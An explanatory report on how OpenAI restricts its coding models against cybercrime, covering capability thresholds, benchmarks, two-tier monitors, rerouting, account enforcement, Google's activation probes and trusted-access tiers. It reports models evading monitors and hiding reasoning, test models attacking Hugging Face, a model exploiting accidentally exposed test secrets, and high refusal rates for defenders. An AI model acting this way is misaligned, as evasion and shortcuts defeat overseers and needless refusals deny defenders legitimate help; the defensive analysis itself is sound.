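# Restrictions on coding models to block cybercrime, and why they do not remove the capability

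## The bank-theft example and the High cyber threshold

AI coding models are language models that write, test and run computer programs on a user's instructions. A model that can follow a large program closely enough to repair it can often also find the mistakes that would let an intruder in. Companies that offer these models therefore restrict their use by training them to refuse certain requests and by monitoring traffic for signs of crime. People disagree about how much these restrictions can achieve, since the model still has the underlying skill.

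On 23 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would begin a series of launches for Codex, its line of coding models and tools, the following week. He added that OpenAI would soon reach the "Cybersecurity High" level of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI would start with product restrictions to block people from using its coding models for cybercrime, he wrote, giving "hack into this bank and steal the money" as an example of such a request. Later it would move to "defensive acceleration", which he described as helping people patch bugs, as its main way of reducing the risk. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) embeds the opening lines of the post. The fullest English wording comes from HackerNoob.tips (2026),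 a small trade site that gets the release date of an earlier Codex model wrong by a year, though its text matches VOI's where the two overlap.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, Altman also justified releasing the models by arguing that the world needs to adopt current models quickly to make its software more secure, because more powerful ones are coming.

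Altman called cybersecurity "inherently dual-use", and this causes most of the difficulty. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both defence and attack. For example, a shop's security team and a thief can both ask where the shop's login page is weak, and the correct answer is the same for both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that followed Altman's post, lists many ordinary defensive tasks that are dual-use, including penetration testing (break-in attempts authorised by a system's owner), the search for unknown flaws and the analysis of malicious software. The bank request is much easier to handle because it names a victim and a crime, and a developer loses nothing by refusing it. But skilled attackers rarely state their aims so plainly, as HackerNoob.tips remarked.

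### What stealing from a bank takes

In February 2016 thieves tried to steal about $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, holds at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By January they had malware inside the bank's network, which let them study how staff made international payments. They also obtained the credentials needed to authorise transfers. They then sent thirty-five false payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The New York Fed blocked thirty of them, worth about $850 million, but five went through, for $101 million. A bank along the route questioned the $20 million bound for Sri Lanka because of a misspelled name, and Bangladesh Bank recovered all of it. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines held under fictitious names, and much of it disappeared through casinos.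 By 2025 Bangladesh Bank had recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million. The United States has charged a North Korean programmer with the hack.

Altman's one-line request covers at least three jobs, which are breaking into the network, writing convincing payment orders and laundering the proceeds. A coding model is most directly relevant to the break-in. To write the payment orders, the thieves patiently observed one bank's routines, possibly with help from an insider. To launder the money, they needed people, accounts and cash businesses. Checks at other banks, unrelated to the security of the network the thieves had entered, stopped nearly nine-tenths of the money.

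OpenAI concluded in its threat analysis that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed by looking at operations or campaigns rather than single actions. It meant sustained efforts that combine several capabilities and aim at espionage, disruption or large-scale financial damage. It distinguished these from what it called conventional cyber abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's usage rules also forbid conventional abuse, but the High cyber threshold is not about that kind of crime.

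### High and Critical

Under the framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do this by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", which roughly means systems whose owners have made a serious effort to protect them. It can also do this by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) that matter in real operations. A model can meet this definition without doing anything that skilled human attackers cannot already do. According to the framework's table, the concern is that automation could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the present balance between offence and defence.

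In December 2025, OpenAI described the High level somewhat differently, writing that a High model could either produce remote exploits for zero-day flaws in well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, hard-to-detect break-ins at companies or industrial plants. An exploit is a working method of attacking a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. Assisting a break-in requires less capability than automating one, so a model could arguably meet the December wording without meeting the framework's.

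Critical, the level above High, also has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model equipped with tools can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. When OpenAI published the current two-level scheme in April 2025, it said that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones.

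Each level carries obligations. For a High model, the table that The Decoder reproduced requires:

- security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, which in practice include protection of the model's parameters against theft;
- safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company;
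- a contribution to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

For Critical capabilities, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. The 2025 table does not describe those safeguards, and under it OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, criticized the company for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

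### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, thirteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. In December 2025, OpenAI had reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a standard kind of hacking exercise, rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It also said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

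To decide, OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It matched each skill to a test and set a minimum score for a model to reach on each one.

The first test, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, measures whether a model can break into deliberately flawed programs to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has a scripted solution and tests skills in isolation, so the test shows little about running a real campaign. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications, but it doesn't cover operating systems or any other kind of target. The third, Cyber Range, measures whether a model can carry an operation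 through several stages in an emulated network, but the network lacks defenders who might notice and interrupt the operation, and the clutter that builds up over years of use.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%), in a run that used 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges. It improved more clearly on Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex had solved 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in sixteen tries, which is a better test of whether a capability exists than of how reliable it is. The model failed two new scenarios, on evading defences and attacking network infrastructure, and one older scenario. In early attempts it solved the defence-evasion scenario, and another about a flaw in a web server's encryption, by using secrets that the test's builders had accidentally exposed.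 After OpenAI fixed this, the model found the intended flaw in the web server but could no longer solve the defence-evasion scenario.

OpenAI said that passing all three tests was necessary for High capability but not sufficient. The model had passed all three, so OpenAI said it could not rule out High capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Outside testing did not settle the question either. Irregular, a security lab that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored slightly lower than the older model on vulnerability research, at 72% against 75%. These comparisons are rough because Irregular ran the older model in different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning across a multi-stage operation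 under realistic constraints. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software, both open and proprietary. A model with these results could plausibly automate parts of finding flaws but be unable to run a campaign against a defended target. Either ability alone would be enough to meet the framework's High threshold.

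Altman's launch post dropped the qualification and called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that line alongside the company's more careful statement about the lack of definitive evidence. The careful statement is the accurate one. I think it also reflects the more demanding policy under the framework's own logic, because anyone who claims that a model is safe to release without the High safeguards has to prove it. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised OpenAI for putting the burden of proof there.

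He was much harsher about the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI stated in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that, for internal use, it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task independently over a long period. thezvi thought the original text was clear and believed that OpenAI had broken its own framework. He added that OpenAI should have applied the safeguards even on its own reading, because it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and so could not rule that out either. His second point is hard to answer because OpenAI had just applied the same reasoning to cyber capability.

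### Jailbreaks, monitors, recall and precision

The High classification required OpenAI to protect the released model against misuse. Discussions of how well such safeguards work use a few common terms.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it for other tasks or share it.

Because training a model to refuse can fail in this way, developers add a monitor, an automated system separate from the model's own judgement. It reads users' prompts, the model's outputs and its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software), and flags or blocks those that break policy. A monitor can catch what a jailbroken model lets through, but it has the same dual-use problem because it too must judge from the text whether a person is defending a system or attacking it.

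Recall and precision measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a monitor flags 300 requests, 90 of them harmful. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%. It misses 10 harmful requests and flags 210 harmless ones. Either number means little alone, because a monitor that flagged every request would have perfect recall but only 1% precision.

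Developers can adjust how sensitive the monitor is, but catching more attacks usually means more false alarms. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI chose high recall and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work. This mostly affects security professionals, whose requests look most like an attacker's. It also affects the company's reviewers, because a long queue of false alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

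### From High to Critical

A month later, OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, with the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Its models stayed at High through GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

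On 1 September, a little under seven months after the first High launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model now called GPT-6 Astra as the company's first at the Critical level. This was a positive finding, which OpenAI had not made for GPT-5.3-Codex at launch. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

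This is OpenAI's account of its own model, but the evidence differs in kind from February's, which came from exercises with planted weaknesses and no active defenders. Here the model found new flaws in software that skilled people had worked to secure, which is close to the first Critical condition as written. The published benchmark results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a looser setting that OpenAI intends for defenders, not the default version that ordinary customers get.

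The 2025 table prescribed a halt, and OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after a July incident in which other OpenAI models under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* states that safeguards at this level must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it does not set out a general Critical standard. OpenAI nonetheless judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

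## How requests are refused, filtered, rerouted and traced to accounts

The safeguards that OpenAI built for GPT-5.3-Codex set the pattern for its later models, including Astra. OpenAI trained some into the model. Others are separate programs that monitor the traffic between user and model, and the rest apply to the user's account.

Suppose a user logs in to Codex, gives it the address of a company's web server, and asks it to find a weakness and show that an attacker could use it. Either a tester working for the company or a thief might send this request.

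### Three classes of request

OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three main classes, which it uses to train the model, run the monitor and decide which accounts its staff review first.

- Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker as well.
- High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, searches for flaws that the model carries out as an agent, scanning on a large scale, and the use of attack toolkits against hardened systems. It stops short of stealing data, deploying malware or destroying anything.
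- Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts against someone else's systems. They include producing working malware, stealing credentials or data, and chained exploitation, which means using several flaws in sequence to get deeper into a system.

Altman's bank request is plainly a harmful action. The web-server request is harder to classify because that depends largely on whether the server's owner has authorised the test. If the owner has, the request is high-risk dual use at most, but otherwise the same request is the start of an attack on a third party. A user can claim authorisation in one sentence, and a monitor cannot confirm it from the text. OpenAI acknowledged that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they share definitions. Its testers also labelled the monitor's mistakes under an earlier version of the policy, which OpenAI has since revised.

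### Refusals and safe completion

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, and to refuse harmful actions or steer the conversation away from them. For high-risk dual-use requests, it trained the model to "safe-complete", meaning to give the most helpful answer it can while leaving out the high-risk part. In the web-server case, a safe completion might explain how to plan an authorised test and fix common weaknesses, but would not include a working attack. This would still help the company's tester more than a flat refusal.

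OpenAI's descriptions of this training don't quite agree. In one summary, the model generally completes dual-use requests and holds back only on unauthorised destructive acts. The fuller description also applies safe completion to high-risk dual-use requests. Yet the access rules give logged-in users high-risk capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. That would be impossible if the model always withheld high-risk material, so the trained boundary is probably looser in practice than the fuller description suggests.

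To check the training, OpenAI measured how often the model complied with the policy on examples kept out of the training data. Some examples came from real traffic, and OpenAI wrote others to cover situations that are rare in that traffic. They included ordinary conversations, tasks in which the model acted as an agent, and scenarios based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. GPT-5.3-Codex complied more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it was more helpful with legitimate security work. A model can raise its compliance score by refusing more, so OpenAI had reason to accept a slightly lower score from a model that helps defenders more.

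Trained refusals are part of a model's parameters, so OpenAI can't switch them off for one customer as it can a filter. It ran into this problem in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes how Daybreak Blue, the looser setting for defenders, removes the screening around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused some requests, such as penetration tests of live systems, so OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

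### The two-tier monitor

The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex is similar to one that OpenAI built to guard an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, against biological misuse. The Codex monitor is meant to block prompts and responses classed as high-risk dual use or harmful actions.

The first tier is a small, fast classifier that determines only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. Most coding work doesn't, so this check saves OpenAI the cost of running a large model on all of it. Cybersecurity content goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI published for checking content against a written policy. The safety reasoner classifies each response under the policy's classes, if any apply, and this determines whether the user may see it.

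Because the monitor has access to a coding agent's tool calls, it can detect misuse that a filter reading only the user's messages would miss. For example, a user might ask only for a "health check" of the web server, and the agent might then run commands that scan thousands of other machines.

With two tiers, anything the first misses never reaches the second. OpenAI set the first tier to catch at least 90% of cyber-related content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. If it passed on 90% of harmful requests and the safety reasoner caught 80% of those, the pair would catch 72%. The real figure could be higher, since an explicit request for an attack is presumably easier to recognise as cyber-related than a routine question about passwords. The monitor also has many chances to detect misuse during a long agent session.

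### Blocking and rerouting

Logged-in users start with access to high-risk dual-use capabilities, so the web-server request might well get an answer the first time. Traffic that the monitor flags may be blocked or rerouted to a weaker model.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, says that requests rerouted from GPT-5.3-Codex go to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small share of traffic, but it warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security. It promised to notify users when their requests were rerouted, though at first only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed the notice, with other versions due to follow within days. Customers whose own software calls OpenAI's models through the API can see in their logs which model replied.

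How much protection rerouting gives depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the closest match it tested, are mixed. On the eleven Cyber Range scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven. But in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on vulnerability research (80% against 72%). Those gaps may not mean much, given the difference in software, but there is little reason in these results to think that a rerouted user loses help with finding and exploiting a single flaw. Rerouting more plausibly reduces help with carrying out a long operation from start to finish, which is closer to what the High threshold is about.

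At launch, an account could stay rerouted from one request to the next. An affected user could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for users who verify their identity. OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Request-level checks disrupt the tester much less, because one flagged question about a server doesn't affect unrelated programming.

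For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an additional automated check that can pause a response while the check runs. If the response passes, it continues. If it doesn't, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. In some cases the user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. Codex does not make that switch silently, whereas OpenAI previously made the switch for the user.

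OpenAI only partly carried out its plan to stop judging whole accounts. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, every request from it can get the extra check, including those unrelated to security or biology. These checks are temporary, but new risky activity prolongs them. OpenAI also planned to apply them across products, so someone's work in Codex could slow down their conversations in ChatGPT. A notice does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

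### Strikes, human review and suspension

OpenAI uses a system of strikes to add up each account's risk over time, because a month of requests might reveal whether the user is a security tester or a criminal when a single request often can't. When the safety reasoner flags a Codex session, the session goes through further automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, human review. The review covers how much real-world harm the account's activity could cause and what the user appears to intend.

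OpenAI can respond by warning the user, restricting the account's access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspending or banning the account. It doesn't forbid high-risk dual-use activity in itself, but may act when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as a user probing a web server and then asking for help taking passwords from it. Users who show no such signs but often rely on high-risk capabilities must verify their identity to keep them.

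OpenAI's argument that the model was safe to release relies heavily on account enforcement. The company accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after launch, but said that anyone who did would still be subject to detection and enforcement. This is reasonable for a careless attacker who keeps using the same account, because even late detection can interrupt a campaign that takes weeks. The argument is weaker for someone whose jailbreak also evades the monitor, since most enforcement begins with a flag from the monitor. Banned users may also return under new identities, and OpenAI listed failures to recognise them among the remaining risks.

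A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API may send requests from thousands of its own users through one account, so banning that account would punish all of them for what one person did. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to their requests that distinguishes one end user from another. It can then trace a pattern of risky requests to a particular user.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives customers a strong reason to supply an identifier for each user. If suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that has not set up these identifiers. If the organisation has set them up, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who think a restriction is mistaken can ask support to lift it before its seven-day period ends. But an identifier does not tell OpenAI who the person is. If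 a customer lets anyone open a new account in seconds, the same person can appear under many identifiers, so their value depends on how well the customer keeps track of its users.

OpenAI does not keep traffic from organisations that have a Zero Data Retention agreement with it. It also checks their requests individually, presumably because it can't review stored conversations later. A suspicious request may return an error, sometimes after part of the response has arrived. These rules apply to the API, and OpenAI notes that Codex has different safeguards.

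### The sandbox and its network switch

Codex runs commands as well as writing code, and by default it runs them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can access. In the cloud version, the agent works in a container that OpenAI hosts, with no network access unless the user turns it on. On a user's own computer, operating system features prevent the agent from reaching the network or editing files outside the current project.

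When OpenAI launched the cloud version, the agent had no network access while it worked. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves, since a program often needs components that the agent must download. They can now choose for each project whether the agent may reach particular sites or the entire internet. On their own machines, they can also approve commands that run outside the sandbox. Administrators can manage these settings for an organisation.

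With the default settings, the agent in the web-server example could not contact the server. But the user could change those settings, so the sandbox offers limited protection against deliberate misuse. It mostly protects well-meaning users from accidents and from prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An attacker can turn on network access to let the agent reach a target, or run the finished code somewhere else. Irregular turned off the sandbox and its approval prompts when it tested the model, which was necessary to measure what the model could do.

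### Google's probes

Running a second language model, such as OpenAI's safety reasoner, over every conversation takes a lot of computation. If the monitor is about as capable as the model it monitors, it can double the total. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, studies a method that needs less. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the prompt is an attack request. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

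The simplest kind is a linear probe. For a prompt of *n* tokens, with activations *x*₁ to *xₙ* from one layer in the middle of the model, it computes

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*xₙ*)

where *w* is a set of weights learned from labelled examples. The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The trouble is the averaging. If a harmful request of 100 tokens is part of a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about one nine-thousandth of the average, and the harmless text drowns it out. This is a practical matter for coding models, because programmers often give them whole codebases to read.

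Kramár and colleagues tried several ways around this. The probe they selected for further tests computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score, so a harmful passage stands out however much ordinary text surrounds it. They trained the probe only on short prompts. In their experiments, training on long prompts as well took 22 times the computing resources.

They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to act as monitors. The table gives some of the error rates. The averaging probe is the linear probe described above, and the last column shows the error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reads the text of the prompt.

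| Kind of prompt | Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
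| Attack requests that another model had disguised | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design almost eliminated the problem with long prompts. On short attack requests it did as well as a full language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was much worse at recognising attacks that develop over several turns or are deliberately disguised. The language model wasn't good at recognising disguised requests either, missing about a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

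They then combined the two methods, so that the probe alone decides the clear cases, both harmless and harmful, and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. One version had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex also runs a cheap check before an expensive one, but its first tier determines only the subject of the conversation, and every cyber-related item goes on to the safety reasoner.

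To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because these weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack can still count for more than one false alarm. If there were a thousand ordinary prompts for every attack, it would count about a hundred times as much. Their approach is therefore closer than the weights suggest to OpenAI's choice to catch as much as possible and tolerate false alarms.

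The study covers probes that read prompts, while OpenAI's monitor also covers responses and tool calls. Google has since added probes informed by the study to public versions of Gemini.

### What OpenAI added for Astra

OpenAI adopted a similar technique in mid-2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which it first used with GPT-5.6 Sol and a sister model, Terra. These classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it, then either resumes or blocks the text. OpenAI uses this pause for higher-risk cases. It has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models.

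For Astra, the two-tier monitor still scans every conversation. Its first tier now combines classifiers that read activations with updated versions of the older classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second tier, the safety reasoner. An attack request has to get past every classifier to avoid the second tier, but more harmless content is also likely to be sent there.

OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk, which makes the model refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. OpenAI also gave the monitor more context for these users, so that it can detect abuse that isn't apparent from one message. An account's history already affected which model answered and whether the user kept access with GPT-5.3-Codex, but with Astra it can also change how the model responds. A tester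 whose earlier work raised flags might have the web-server request refused, while a colleague with a clean record would get help with at least part of it. OpenAI can also prompt higher-risk users to apply for trusted access, or move them into a stricter blocking configuration without suspending them.

#### Monitoring the model as well as the user

In designing the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI mostly assumed that the danger would come from a person. After the attack on Hugging Face, it also had to guard against harmful action by the model itself. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had added misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work outside the company, which took significant computing power.

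This second monitor reads the whole conversation, including the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It checks whether the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether to continue.

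The detailed description has more caveats than the announcement. The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to one older API interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some other API requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation, because it can't link one request to the next.

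Reliance on the chain of thought is a more serious weakness. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade detection in tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also reported that in its other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. In tests of the smaller GPT-6 Sol, monitors with access to the model's actions detected sabotage much better than those with access only to its reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring because Astra's monitor has access to both, but it also means that detection may depend more on what a model has already done.

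#### Advanced cyber work in the public version

For users outside its trusted access programme, OpenAI particularly restricts the use of agents to search for flaws on a large scale and the development of chained exploits. Two days before the release, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power.

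OpenAI measured how much the restrictions hold back by testing the same model, Astra, at two access settings. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For cyber red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These differences come entirely from the access setting. The web-server request is for a proof-of-concept exploit, so an ordinary user of Astra would usually not get one. The tasks are OpenAI's own, and they measure how Astra responds to requests for defensive work, not how well it withstands attempts to get round the safeguards.

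The stricter safeguards do not apply to every model in the family. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treats both as High but not Critical, and gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6.

#### Later changes

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described the company's approach as a combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The main addition that autumn dealt with adversarial distillation, a different route to the capability in which someone uses a model's outputs without permission to train another model. The new model may acquire the original's cyber skills without its refusals, and its owner can run it without OpenAI's monitoring.

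A model's private reasoning is especially useful for training another model because it contains steps that the final answer omits. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test measured only how well the hidden reasoning was protected. Users can still see ordinary answers, and OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defence may learn skills that also serve attackers.

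## Identity checks and tiers of access

The text of a dual-use request doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so a filter refuses both or helps both, depending on how strict it is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), released with GPT-5.3-Codex, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which either could send. OpenAI therefore decided to also consider who is asking.

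An identity check can discourage misuse, even though it doesn't reveal a person's purpose. Criminals have more reason than security workers to avoid giving their real names, so fewer of them should apply. Those who do apply take a greater risk, because a banned person can't return as easily with a new email address and the developer can give their name to the police.

Suppose that 1,000 people want help writing exploits and that ten of them are criminals. If an identity check puts off nine of the criminals and a fifth of everyone else, 793 people remain, and only one is a criminal. The developer can then answer requests it would otherwise have to refuse. But 198 honest people lose that help, perhaps because they work anonymously or need an answer today, and the remaining criminal faces weaker safeguards than before.

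### From the February pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work. Individuals could join by verifying their identity. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this meant sending a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed. Businesses could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

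On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less often. It could also analyse compiled software, the form of a program that computers run, without the source code that programmers write. Defenders need this skill to study malware, which rarely comes with source code, but it is just as useful to someone looking for flaws in a commercial product.

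OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access. OpenAI wanted objective criteria and automated checks because it thought deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate. But it did something close to that for the top tier, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

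The company also warned that permissive models might be unavailable with Zero Data Retention, or limited on other companies' platforms, where it can see less of what users do. An identity check is less useful if the developer can't see what the person does afterwards.

#### The same request at different levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the May models answered the same requests. The first was for a proof-of-concept exploit of a published flaw in a web framework. With default access, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or offered safer help, such as a program to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote a working demonstration. The second was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered a defensive alternative, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tested it on a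 local copy.

Neither request included evidence that the website's owner had agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A photo of an ID helps only with the first of these. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, which describes the programme's current form, also lists controls on the scope of the work. OpenAI's guidance lets customers specify which systems an agent may touch, so these limits protect better against an agent going beyond its permitted scope than against a customer lying about what they are authorised to do.

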